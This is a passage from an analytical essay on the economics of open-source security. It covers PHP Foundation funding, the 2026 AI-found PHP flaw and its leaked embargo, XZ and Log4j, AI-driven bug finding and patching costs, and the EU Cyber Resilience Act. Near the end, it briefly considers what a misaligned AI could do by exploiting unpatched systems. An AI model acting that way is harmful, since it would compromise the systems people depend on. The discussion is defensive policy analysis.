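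By the end of 2025 the PHP Foundation had contracts with 11 developers, some of them part-time, who had written about 42% of the year's changes to PHP's core. Even if the foundation had spent all its money on them, they would have received an average of only about $71,000 each. Reuters' *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026) gives a much lower headcount, perhaps because the director did not count contractors as staff.

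A few companies provide much of the PHP Foundation's money. Open Collective's *PHP Foundation* page, the public record of donations, lists $512,500 from Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, and $426,670 from JetBrains. GoDaddy, one of the world's largest web hosts, has given $48,000 since December 2024, equal to two years of the foundation's $24,000-a-year Gold membership.

The PHP Foundation offers its members a logo on its website, mentions in its newsletter and a seat on an advisory board. It can withhold these benefits from companies that don't pay, which it can't do with PHP itself. But companies that value the publicity won't necessarily give as much as PHP's security is worth to them, let alone to everyone else.

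### From the first signs to the patch

At the end of 2023, the German government's Sovereign Tech Fund, which pays for work on open-source software, agreed to fund a security audit of PHP, according to the PHP Foundation's *Impact and Transparency Report 2023* (2024). The French security company Quarkslab carried out the audit over two months in 2024. It was PHP's first external audit in years, and it covered only the most critical parts of the code because there wasn't enough money to audit the rest.

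The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* lists 27 findings, 17 of them with security implications and three of high severity. It reports that PHP's developers dealt with all of them.

While fixing one of these problems, a developer under contract to the PHP Foundation noticed signs of another in how PHP manages memory. Somebody suggested that an attacker might be able to exploit it, but nobody found a way, and the team had other problems whose effects were clear. The foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes what followed.

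The security team came up with several possible repairs, each with a serious drawback. According to Constantin (2026) in *A structural failure*, one would have broken existing programs, another would have given attackers a new way to knock servers offline, and a third would have required changes to thousands of extensions that other people maintain. The team made decisions by consensus and feared choosing the wrong repair. The few developers who knew this part of PHP well had many other duties. Work stopped and restarted over many months.

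Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, writes that officials took no action in 2024, while the foundation describes repeated attempts. Users had no patch in either case. The foundation's account is probably closer to the truth because it is more detailed and hardly flattering.

The uncertainty about the danger ended on 11 August 2026, when a researcher at Calif, the group that later found the critical Java flaw, reported that an attacker could use the memory flaw to run code on a server. Calif had begun another audit of PHP on 30 July as part of an OpenAI programme that supports open-source projects. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem on 11 August, and the security company Wiz followed on 24 August. The repair became the top priority for everyone at the foundation who worked on security. Several people worked on it full-time,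 eventually through weekends and around the clock.

They planned to release patches for this flaw and a related one on 22 October, and to keep both flaws secret until then. Under such an embargo, companies that distribute software get a patch early so they can deliver it to users as soon as the flaw becomes public. The embargo held for about ten weeks.

At around 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online, with a wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score. The foundation brought the release forward by a day, but could not publish the patch immediately because distributors were still preparing it. About five hours later, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack. Calif deleted the video, but copies had already spread.

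According to the foundation, the distributor Chainguard broke the embargo early on 21 October by publishing software that contained the fix. An attacker could then study the fix before most users had it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

The PHP project released the patches later that day. Hundreds of websites had gone offline, including government sites in Europe and elsewhere, according to Reuters' *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026). Many owners had taken their sites down as a precaution (Krazit, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, 2026), so the outages reflect alarm more than damage. Cloudflare saw attempts to exploit the flaws, but by 30 October the world had largely averted a wave of mass website hacks, according to Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026).

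### Servers that may never get the patch

Greig cites an analysis by VirusTotal, a service for checking suspicious files, that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, about 15%, ran end-of-life versions. Only 85,000, less than 2%, ran the newest releases available before the emergency patches.

These figures describe where PHP is running, not how many machines an attacker could break into. One address can serve hundreds of websites, and a server can hide which version it uses, so the number on old versions could well be higher. Talos, the security research arm of the network equipment maker Cisco, estimated that roughly half of vulnerable PHP systems may not get a patch. This estimate is compatible with the lower VirusTotal figure because some owners will also fail to install patches on versions PHP still supports.

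Krebs (2026) reports in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* that the newly patched flaws affect every version of PHP since 5.4, which came out in 2012. The patches cover only PHP 8.2 and later. Owners of servers running older versions must either upgrade, which may mean rewriting parts of their websites, or find a company that still patches the old version.

A bigger budget for PHP's developers would do little for these servers directly. The foundation could pay people to support old versions for longer, which would spare owners a difficult upgrade, but the owners would still have to install the patches. The neglect of old servers falls under the first premise more than the fourth, and it would continue even if PHP were perfectly maintained.

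The exposure figures also suggest how little PHP's upkeep costs relative to its use. In 2025, the foundation spent about 15 cents for each of the 5.1 million addresses that VirusTotal found. A dollar a year from each would have covered its budget six times over, but nobody can bill all of their operators, and none of them would have to pay.

### How much of the delay was due to money

The PHP Foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed both how the security team made decisions and the team's lack of resources. The Foundation asked for donations in the same statement, and had done so a week earlier in Daubois (2026), *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*. It therefore had a reason to emphasise money, but it also admitted a fault in decision-making that donations would not have fixed.

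Money seems to have mattered. Few developers had the necessary knowledge, and they were busy. Ordinary donations went mainly to work on the language. The foundation created its own security team only in May 2026, after it won a grant from Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security, and it announced the team and the grant together (The PHP Foundation, 2026). Once several people could work on the repair full-time, they finished it in ten weeks. The foundation believes this would have been impossible without its funding. PHP Architect's *PHP2Shell Proved PHP Needs Your Money, with Ben Marks* also credits the foundation's money for PHP's readiness for the emergency.

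The PHP Foundation's accounts make a simple shortage of cash a less convincing explanation. The foundation ended 2024 with nearly $600,000 unspent. It had planned to spend up to $1,045,000 that year and spent $635,487. Its *Impact and Transparency Report 2024* (2025) gives a plan of up to $900,000 for 2025, and the foundation spent $784,376. Donors may have reserved some of this money for particular projects, and keeping about a year's spending in reserve is sensible for an organisation that can't count on its sponsors. The foundation may also have had trouble finding people with the right knowledge. Still, it could have afforded another developer for the stalled repair.

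The foundation's spending choices also mattered. In the second half of 2025, with the memory flaw still unrepaired, it hired a contractor who wrote a machine-learning library in PHP. The foundation exists to promote the language, so this was a reasonable choice, and the contractor might not have been able to help with the repair. But it fits a general pattern in which donors and foundations find it easier to support new features than work on a danger that nobody has demonstrated.

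More money would not have given the foundation the power to choose a repair either. PHP belongs to its community, and the security team is separate from the foundation, even though the foundation pays some of its members. Even if a sponsor had given $10 million in 2024, the team would still have needed to agree on a repair. The team has since started moving to majority decisions, which costs almost nothing.

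The disagreement also had an economic cause. A repair that broke thousands of extensions would have immediately burdened their developers and website owners, who would have complained to the security team. The repair would have protected against an attack that might never come, so the team had little to gain from making it. Raising the team's salaries would not have changed that, but paying the developers to adapt their extensions might have.

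The reports of August 2026 ended the stalemate by proving that the flaw was dangerous. Proving this in 2024 would have been very expensive. Wiz's researchers, quoted by Krebs, considered the necessary steps to be "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve", and wrote that AI had substantially lowered the barrier. A larger security budget in 2024 might therefore have paid for months of expert work without producing proof. It would more reliably have paid for building each competing repair and testing it on real websites, which would have given the team a firmer basis for its decision.

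A lack of money therefore seems to explain part of the delay, though perhaps not the largest part. The case supports a weaker form of the fourth premise. People did pay for PHP's upkeep, but too little to keep enough experts free for the difficult repair, and none of those payers had the authority to insist on it.

The German money paid for an audit with a fixed price, a deadline and a report. The repair had none of these, and it was harder than the 27 repairs the developers completed. A sponsor who wants results can buy an audit much more easily than two years of a specialist's time. But finding a flaw does not make the software safer until someone repairs it, and the software may become less safe if news of the flaw leaks first.

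The problem continued after October. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that another serious PHP flaw became public two days after the emergency patches, and that the project was still preparing the update four weeks later.

### What earlier scares paid for

PHP's emergency was at least the fourth in twelve years to draw attention to unpaid maintainers. In April 2014, researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in the free library OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's web traffic. The flaw could expose passwords and the secret keys that protect websites. Steve Marquess, who managed the project's finances, wrote that OpenSSL usually received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer.

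Within weeks of Heartbleed's disclosure, the Linux Foundation, an industry body that supports open-source projects, persuaded more than a dozen technology companies to promise $100,000 a year each for three years. OpenSSL got more full-time developers and an audit. The money did much less for projects that had not yet had a major security failure. The Log4j flaw, for example, was already in the code at that time and stayed there for another seven years.

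Companies pledged far more money after the Log4j flaw became public than they had after Heartbleed. A few weeks after the disclosure, Microsoft and Google put $5 million into a new fund, Alpha-Omega. In May 2022 the Linux Foundation and its security group presented a plan that would cost about $150 million over two years, and companies made initial pledges of about $30 million, a fifth of the total.

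Alpha-Omega is the best evidence that a scare can bring lasting money. Four years later it was still making grants, including the one for PHP's security team. But the jobs it pays for are unlikely to last that long. *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (Barron, 2026) describes the extra developer funded by the PHP grant as a short-term addition.

In the XZ case of March 2024, the danger came from someone who offered to help. XZ is a free compression tool that many Linux systems include. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, worked on it unpaid and had written publicly about his health and lack of time. A person using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years, gained Collin's trust and the right to publish releases, and then hid a backdoor in the code. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it while investigating why some logins took half a second longer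 than usual.

Money could have helped by paying for a colleague, so that Collin didn't have to look for one among strangers. But it would not have been enough by itself, because a paid maintainer who works alone can also trust the wrong contributor. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects in the AI era* (Chiang, 2026) points out that the malicious releases came from an account the project already trusted, and argues that projects lack the capacity to review changes and manage permissions.

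By the autumn of 2026, people who run open-source projects were describing a general shortage of resources. In September, Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, reported that authors at the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, had warned that AI tools were giving maintainers more to review while many projects lacked reliable funding. In November, Politico interviewed more than a dozen people who work on cybersecurity and internet upkeep. "We're running on fumes," said Robin Bender Ginn, director of the OpenJS Foundation, which looks after widely used JavaScript projects, in a passage of the Politico article quoted in Slashdot's *Will AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Lead to Better Funding for Critical Open Source Projects?* (2026).

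Some of Politico's interviewees hoped that the attacks would finally bring more help. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, was "a bit pessimistic" and worried that people would not care enough to act. People who raise money for open source have an interest in describing the need as urgent, but PHP's accounts give his view some support. Donors gave $712,484 in roughly the first 14 months after the alarm over Popov's departure, then $478,767 in 2023, about a fifth less per month. Donations later recovered, but no full year's total passed that first sum until 2025, and by then fewer people and companies were giving.

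## How far AI lowers the cost of finding, fixing and installing

In the PHP case, researchers needed less than two weeks to prove that the flaw was dangerous, but the repair took another ten weeks and many servers may never get it. According to the fifth premise, AI in general makes some hardening work much cheaper but leaves the rest about as expensive as before.

Removing a flaw takes six steps: finding it, confirming that it is real, writing a repair, reviewing the repair, releasing a new version and installing that version on every affected machine. A vendor does the first five for its own products. With open-source code, an outsider often finds and confirms the flaw, and the maintainer does most of the rest. The operator usually installs the new version. The total cost is the sum of all six steps, so making one step free reduces the total only by what that step used to cost.

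### Finding flaws

Finding flaws has become far cheaper. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest, seven automated systems searched 54 million lines of code. They found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 real ones, but produced patches for only 11 of the real ones. Atkinson's *Security Stagflation* puts the average cost at about $152 per completed task.

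In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could search important software for flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month, and that several were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

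These are a company's claims about its own product, but the surge in published flaws in 2026 gives them some support. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of records vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold from the year before, while the number from third parties such as bug bounty programmes rose 1.6-fold. This suggests that AI has so far helped the owners of code most. Few records name the tool that found the flaw, though, so nobody knows how much of the increase is due to AI. Atkinson notes that some of the increase comes from old flaws that have only now received a catalogue number.

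Small organisations have had less access to the best tools. Surnow points out that even after Anthropic expanded the programme, Mythos was open to only about 200 organisations, mostly multinationals, and that smaller ones may be unable to afford the computing or the staff. Restricted access is quickly becoming less of an obstacle. GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, came out four months after Mythos Preview. In a comparison by Anthropic that Lbath and colleagues cite, GLM 5.3 built working attacks on browser flaws in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. A county hospital could therefore soon have a first-rate tool for finding bugs, and so could anyone who wanted to attack it, but the hospital would still need somebody to deal with the results.

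### Confirming that they are real

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's AI search of open-source software had produced 37,966 candidates. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. Anthropic (2026) reports that the six security firms it engaged had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. It calls this human review the "rate limiting step".

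That 94% overstates how many findings deserve a maintainer's time, because it includes flaws that were already reported or that the project is unlikely to fix. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), who works for the vulnerability data vendor VulnCheck, compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two categories, while the maintainers put only 51.3% there. All of these counts are rough, since Garrity also found that Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 repaired flaws when its dashboard showed 421.

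AI can also do much of the work of confirming flaws. Lbath and colleagues cite a system built on a downloadable model whose reports on one company's code were correct 94.5% of the time. But a maintainer who receives a report can't tell whether it came from a system like that or from an unreliable one. Only about 5% of the reports the curl project received in 2025 were valid, and maintainers who see such a low rate are likely to distrust new reports.

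Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, tested a more careful approach in a pilot called Codename MDASH. The pilot turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked, private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). According to a Taiwanese news article, *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026), a Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each flaw by hand and proposed a repair.

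The researchers spent about two days on each project. Each report therefore took about an hour if that means two days of one person's time, or nearly seven hours if all seven researchers worked for two days. At $100 an hour, each report would cost between $100 and $700. Microsoft, which paid for the work, can easily afford that, but it is comparable to the cost of finding a flaw.

By 15 November, maintainers had repaired 55 of the 99 flaws. Most of their work probably comes after reading the security reports. One of them, who works on the image-processing tool ImageMagick, said that reading and understanding a report used to take 30 to 60 minutes. Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects by early November, an average of between seven and eight each, and a maintainer could read that many in a day. Some projects received far more, but even for them most of the work comes after the reading.

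### Writing the repair

An AI model can now draft a patch for a few dollars. The security company 1Password tested the quality of such patches on six serious flaws in open-source programs, including Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. The researchers wanted flaws too recent for the models to have memorised the official fix, one of them told Bressers (2026) in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*. Two models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, each tried 540 times to fix each flaw. The researchers threw out 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official patch, which left 6,080.

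1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives these results:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---:|
| Removed the flaw and did no harm | 26.0% |
| Removed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected more than 67% of the patches to be clean. They deliberately gave the models wrong information in some tests, but even with correct guidance the clean share rose only to 31%. More than a third of the patches that removed the flaw were fragile, because they blocked one route to the dangerous code but left the code in place.

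Each attempt cost between $2 and $3. If about one patch in four is clean, a clean one costs about $10 to produce, but someone has to identify it. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour needs two hours to check each patch, finding a clean one takes almost four checks on average and costs about $770. Making the AI model free would save only about $10 per clean patch. Using AI may still be cheaper than having the engineer write the repair, but most of the cost is now in the checking.

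The study doesn't show that half of all AI patches are faulty, because 1Password chose flaws whose repairs involved several files or functions, which are difficult for people too. It also kept the tools' default settings and capped their spending. After publication, 1Password received feedback that these limits may have held the models back.

Other results are much better. According to Lbath and colleagues, open-source projects had accepted 72 security repairs from Google's CodeMender by October 2025. OpenAI runs a repair service for selected partners, and only 0.53% of its patches were later withdrawn. The withdrawal rate somewhat understates failures, since people withdraw a patch when it causes visible trouble, and one that left the flaw open without causing any would count as a success. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) reports that repair agents tend to make shallow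 edits that stop the observed failure without removing its cause, and that human developers often do the same. In one older study of 4,080 security repairs, about 7% failed to remove the flaw completely.

### The maintainer's decision

A patch for shared code does nothing until a maintainer accepts it. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the Glasswing counts for May, so readers can see how the backlog has changed.

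| Open-source flaws in Anthropic's programme | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day over this period, and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent nothing more. The real position is probably better, because many of the reports were recent, some of the flaws may not be worth repairing, and Anthropic misses patches that projects release without announcing them.

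Companies have moved much faster on code they own. In three weeks, customers of a Claude security tool used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these customers fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Google's well-staffed Chrome team took 16 to 26 days in 2026 to fix flaws whose reports named an AI finder, compared with 36 to 45 days for outside reports in general. Across a broader sample of vendors, the median time from report to fix has been between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016.

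The way a flaw is reported may also affect whether it gets fixed. Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers had repaired 5% to 26% of the flaws that outsiders reported in bulk, and 58% to 94% of those in small, selective programmes. MDASH's rate, 56% so far, is close to that of the selective group. Within Glasswing, maintainers had patched 25% of the flaws that an outside firm had checked first and 5% of those that Anthropic sent directly. The programmes also differ in how serious their flaws were and how long ago they reported them, so careful checking may not explain all of the difference in repair rates.

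Attaching a proposed fix to each bug report does not solve the problem either. The security company Trail of Bits runs a programme that does this. It reported 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases, and 1,357 were confirmed. Maintainers merged 466 fixes and had yet to decide on another 213. In most projects, nobody pays maintainers for this work. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library that took part in MDASH, said that finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck and that repair depends entirely on maintainers' limited time.

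### From a finished repair to a protected machine

Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw in the latest working copy of their code but forget to fix the released versions that people run. Copying a fix into an older version is called backporting. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Roi Nisimi of the cloud security company Orca Security says he searched for missing backports and found thousands. The maintainers usually knew they were fixing a security flaw and often said so in a public note attached to the change. Attackers can read the note and target the released version. Nisimi's total does not show how many of these flaws an attacker could exploit.

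This step looks relatively easy to make cheaper. Lbath and colleagues mention an AI agent that backports repairs to older versions of the Linux kernel, and the kernel's maintainers accepted every backport it submitted. Somebody still has to decide which versions to support and publish the new releases. Only 14 of the 55 repairs from MDASH had reached an official release by mid-November.

Operators then have to choose which releases to install first. For years, the US standards agency NIST helped them for free by adding a severity score and a list of affected products to every published flaw in its National Vulnerability Database. NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April it would do this only for flaws that met certain criteria. According to Atkinson, these are flaws that attackers are known to be using and flaws in software that the federal government uses or has designated critical. NIST's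 analysts processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, or about 3,500 a month. This was 45% more than in any earlier year, but they still fell behind. In October 2026, nearly 17,000 flaws were published.

NIST's decision was sensible for an agency with a fixed staff, but it shifts the work to operators. If a flaw takes half an hour to assess and 10,000 operators each assess it, they spend 5,000 hours on work that one analyst could have done for everyone in half an hour. Vendors' severity scores reduce this duplication, and AI may reduce it further. NIST says it is developing automated systems for the work.

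Installing patches has not become faster overall. Atkinson cites Verizon figures showing that the typical organisation faced about 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier, and that the average time to fully resolve one rose from 32 to 43 days. Orca Security found that 46% of organisations still had the Log4j flaw somewhere in their systems, years after a free patch was released.

In a Linux Foundation survey of 308 people who work on security, the most common reason for postponing a fix was the risk of breaking something (28%), followed by lack of time (22%). OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports that 83% were worried about the extra upkeep from frequent updates and only 44% felt prepared for it. The article is by the head of a company that helped sponsor the survey and sells software for managing components. Even so, the fear of breakage is rational.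 A hospital suffers at once if an update stops its booking system, but its patients bear much of the loss if a missing update lets in an intruder. Installing, the step whose cost AI has lowered least, is therefore also where the operator's interests differ most from everyone else's.

### What better tools do to the shortfall

The worked example can show how much of the underinvestment would remain if AI made every step cheaper. Suppose AI makes each dollar of security spending ten times as effective, raising a from 0.0001 to 0.001.

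| Case | Firm's spending | Social optimum | Excess cost to society |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original example | $90,000 | $190,000 | $100,000 |
| Spending is ten times as effective | about $30,600 | about $62,200 | about $32,000 |
| Expected losses also rise tenfold | $99,000 | $199,000 | $100,000 |

With the better tools, the firm cuts its security budget by two-thirds and is still safer. Its spending used to cut the chance of a break-in to a tenth of the unprotected level and now cuts it to about a thirty-second. The expected loss to outsiders falls from $300,000 to about $95,000. Better tools can therefore help outsiders a lot even if the firm's incentives don't change. The firm still spends only about half of what would be best, because it keeps much of the saving instead of buying more protection with it.

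In the last row, AI also helps attackers, and the firm's and outsiders' expected losses both rise tenfold. The firm now spends $99,000, and the excess cost to society returns to exactly $100,000. With this function, and with outsiders losing $3 for every $1 the firm loses, society's total cost is 5√(vL/a) − 1/a when the firm considers only its own losses and 4√(vL/a) − 1/a at the social optimum. The excess cost is the difference, √(vL/a), which depends only on the ratio of expected losses to the effectiveness of spending, so it doesn't change if AI multiplies both by the same amount.

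The result relies heavily on the assumption that AI improves the whole chain of work. If half of the firm's money goes on finding flaws, and only that step becomes free, spending is only twice as effective and the excess cost falls from $100,000 to about $71,000. To make spending ten times as effective, AI would have to cut the combined cost of all six steps by nine-tenths. It may have cut the cost of finding flaws by that much, but it clearly hasn't done so for review and installation.

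The tenfold rise in losses is also only an assumption. The National Academies note that there is no widely accepted way to measure AI's abilities in this area, and Atkinson warns that the figures used in models like Gordon and Loeb's come from a time when flaws were expensive to find. The evidence so far is less alarming than the table. Lbath and colleagues found that, for flaws the US government lists as exploited within 90 days of publication, the median delay before listing has stayed between two and five days every year since 2022. Defenders may be keeping up, attackers may not yet have made much use of AI, or the official list may miss some of what attackers do.

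The formula also treats security as something a firm can buy in any quantity, whereas a single repair is all or nothing. The repair from the start of the argument would prevent $3,000 of losses, of which the owner would bear only $500. If AI cuts the total cost of the repair from $1,000 to $400, the owner pays for it out of self-interest and the underinvestment disappears. If AI writes the patch for nothing but testing it still costs $600, the owner refuses, and society loses a repair worth five times its cost. The fifth premise can therefore matter even when the remaining cost is small, as long as it exceeds the losses the owner would bear.

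### Reasons to expect the remaining costs to fall

An optimist can accept that all this is true in 2026 and still expect the fifth premise to fail before long, because a program contains a limited number of flaws. If AI finds 300 flaws in one program, and its maintainers repair 30 and introduce five each month, the backlog is gone in a year, and then they only have to fix new flaws. Something like this seems to have happened to the operating system OpenBSD, where researchers saw the number of flaws decline after years of audits, although a study of other mature software found no clear decline.

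AI may also improve the defender's odds in Anderson's thought experiment, where a defender finds thousands of bugs but probably misses the one the attacker has found. Anderson assumes that both search more or less at random. If they use similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws, so a defender who searches first removes many of the flaws the attacker would have used. The PHP flaw, which separate teams reported within weeks of each other, fits this pattern. An older estimate was that others rediscover only about 6% of secretly held flaws in a year.

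Public records do not yet show flaws running out. From July to October 2026, people reported severe flaws at least ten years old between 6 and 11 times as often as in 2025, in the software whose age Lbath and colleagues could establish. Reports would rise in the same way during the first year of a successful effort to clear out flaws, so the rise doesn't show whether a large supply is running down or is practically endless.

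AI repair has also improved quickly. In early 2024, models mostly carried out single steps that a person had specified. By October 2025, agents were writing and checking patches for real software without help, and by September 2026 the best had reached a level that Lbath and colleagues rate as expert. 1Password's result for the models of mid-2026 may therefore soon be out of date. When the company consulted Anthropic about its findings, Anthropic recommended checking patches by running the code instead of only reading it, with experts making the final decision. AI can run thousands of tests cheaply, and if a maintainer could trust the tests, approving a patch might take minutes.

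Automatic updates handle the last step, installation, by taking the decision away from the owner, whose incentive is weak. The first premise therefore no longer applies to that step. When a browser updates itself, the vendor pays once and even owners with nothing at stake get the repair. In one study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines, silent updates took 27 days to patch half of them, compared with 41 days for manual updates.

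Operators of other systems may need to install far fewer patches than the total number of published flaws suggests. Atkinson cites an analysis by FIRST, an international association of security response teams, which found that only about 7% of the flaws published in 2026 were in use by attackers or reasonably likely to be. The number that need urgent patching has barely changed.

The optimists already seem to be right about some software. The makers of the main browsers own their code, employ people to repair it and can update most users' machines themselves, so they can turn cheap bug-finding into protection without waiting for anyone else. The fifth premise is much stronger where the work passes from an outside finder to an unpaid maintainer and then to thousands of operators, because any of them can stop it.

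### New code, published repairs and devices without updates

The supply of flaws is limited only if programs stop changing, and AI is adding code quickly. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* reports that AI-written code is about as likely to contain vulnerabilities as code written by people. If a company produces three times as much code at the same quality, it also produces three times as many flaws. In the Linux Foundation survey, 58% of respondents said they were releasing code faster than security reviewers could check it, and 60% said AI tools had increased the number of outside components in their software. Each of those components will also need patching.

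New code could be better than this. Memory errors fell from 76% of vulnerabilities in Google's Android in 2019 to below 20% in 2025, as developers wrote more of the new code in languages that rule such errors out. Developers can also have AI search new code before release, as Vitalik Buterin recommends. At that stage, a repair needs no embargo and nobody has to install it. New code is still a reason to doubt that the backlog will clear by itself, but a company that wants to can keep its own new code fairly free of vulnerabilities at little cost.

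Published patches help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed and work out how to exploit machines that haven't been updated. This used to take skill and time. Mythos Preview has done it for browsers within hours, and GLM 5.3 built attacks on six releases of Firefox using only information that was public when each came out. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that even scattered public clues about a flaw may now be enough for an attacker to work from, which makes it harder for open-source projects to prepare a patch in secret.

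A patch can therefore make people who haven't installed it less safe. Automatic updates help less with this than the comparison of 27 days with 41 suggests. If machines update at a steady rate and half have the patch after 27 days, only about 2.5% have it after one day, when an AI-built attack could be ready. To protect most of its users before then, a vendor would have to get the patch to them within hours.

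Updating very quickly is still risky, because attackers sometimes slip malicious code into a new release, as Jia Tan did with XZ. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* found that half of organisations use some outside components within a day of release, and warns that this can leave an application less secure overall. Waiting a few days gives others time to notice a malicious release, but it leaves known flaws open, and AI has made that more dangerous.

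Exploitation figures have held steady, which suggests that criminals are not yet making much use of AI to learn from patches. The figures are less reassuring about a misaligned AI, because criminals can make money from stolen passwords and old flaws and so may have little need for anything better. What an AI could do to a partly patched internet depends on its abilities, and the demonstrations with Mythos Preview and GLM 5.3 are better evidence of those than what ransomware gangs do now.

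Devices that can't be updated are the hardest to secure with AI. The owner of an outdated PHP server can upgrade it, but a home router or an old hospital scanner often has no newer version to install. AI might be able to write a patch, but many devices accept only software signed by their maker, which may have closed or stopped supporting them. AI can still find the flaws in these devices, but that mainly helps attackers when the flaws can't be fixed.

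The owner's remaining options are to replace the device or isolate it from other systems. Governments recommend isolation, but Lbath and colleagues found no measurements of how well it works. Replacement works, but AI has done little to change its price. Suppose a new router costs $80, and the old one exposes its owner to $10 of expected losses and everyone else to $200. The owner will keep the old router, just as the owners of the webcams in the Mirai attack kept using theirs.

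## Security rules for products and operators

The sixth premise is that regulation and public money will not close the gap in time. Rules that apply before a product goes on sale avoid some of the problems with lawsuits. Nobody has to prove which flaw an intruder used, and a small firm that couldn't pay for a disaster may be able to afford the safer design the rules require.

The most ambitious rules of this kind are in the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which makes security a condition of selling connected products in the EU. The act writes into law the "secure by design" principle, which holds that makers should build security in before a product ships rather than leave it to users. Makers have had to report attacks on their products since 11 September 2026. Almost all their other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

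### Which products the Act covers

The Act applies to hardware and software that people can be expected to connect, directly or indirectly, to a device or network. That includes home routers, operating systems, phone apps and industrial controllers. It also includes any online service from the maker that the product needs to work. A free app is covered if the company uses it to make money in another way. Makers outside the EU have the same duties as those inside it for whatever they sell there.

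The Act excludes medical devices, cars, certified aviation products and marine equipment, mostly because other EU laws cover them. It also excludes products made exclusively for defence or national security.

### What makers have to do

A product must go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. It must also control who gets access, protect the data it holds and limit its attack surface, the points where someone can attack it. The maker writes a risk assessment to decide how these requirements apply, so a smart light bulb will need less protection than a firewall.

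One requirement deals directly with an externality by obliging products to minimise the harm they do to services on other people's devices and networks. A webcam maker therefore has to consider people other than its customers, such as the victims of the Mirai attack. A widely known default password would probably also break the rule on secure settings.

After the sale, the maker must keep testing the product, repair vulnerabilities "without delay" and supply security updates for free. Consumer products should normally install these updates automatically unless the owner opts out. The automatic-update rule doesn't apply to equipment for industrial sites and professional networks, where an automatic update could interrupt operations, so the operator of a pump controller, for example, still decides when to patch it.

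Makers also have to keep a software bill of materials, but it only has to list the top-level components. Log4j was often a component of another component, so a list that met the minimum could leave it out.

The maker must handle vulnerabilities for as long as it expects people to use the product. This support period must be at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. The Act names routers, operating systems and industrial control systems as products that often need longer. Before they pay, buyers must be able to see the month and year when support ends, so they can compare products on one aspect of security without any expertise.

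AI could make the ban on known vulnerabilities much stricter than its drafters expected. A maker that runs a good AI model on its code may find 300 flaws, and must then repair the exploitable ones before it can sell the product. That could tempt makers not to look for flaws. The duty to carry out "effective and regular" tests should limit this, especially if a national authority can run the same model on the finished product and ask the maker why it missed the flaws that turn up.

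### Who checks, and what a breach costs

Most makers will check their own products. They will draw up technical documents, declare that the product meets the requirements and add the CE mark, which it needs to be sold in the EU.

The Act is stricter about two classes of "important" products. Makers of browsers, password managers, operating systems and routers can assess their own products only if they follow an approved standard or certification scheme; otherwise they must use an independent assessor. Firewalls and the software that runs virtual machines always need outside assessment or certification. The Commission can also require certificates for a few "critical" products, such as smartcards.

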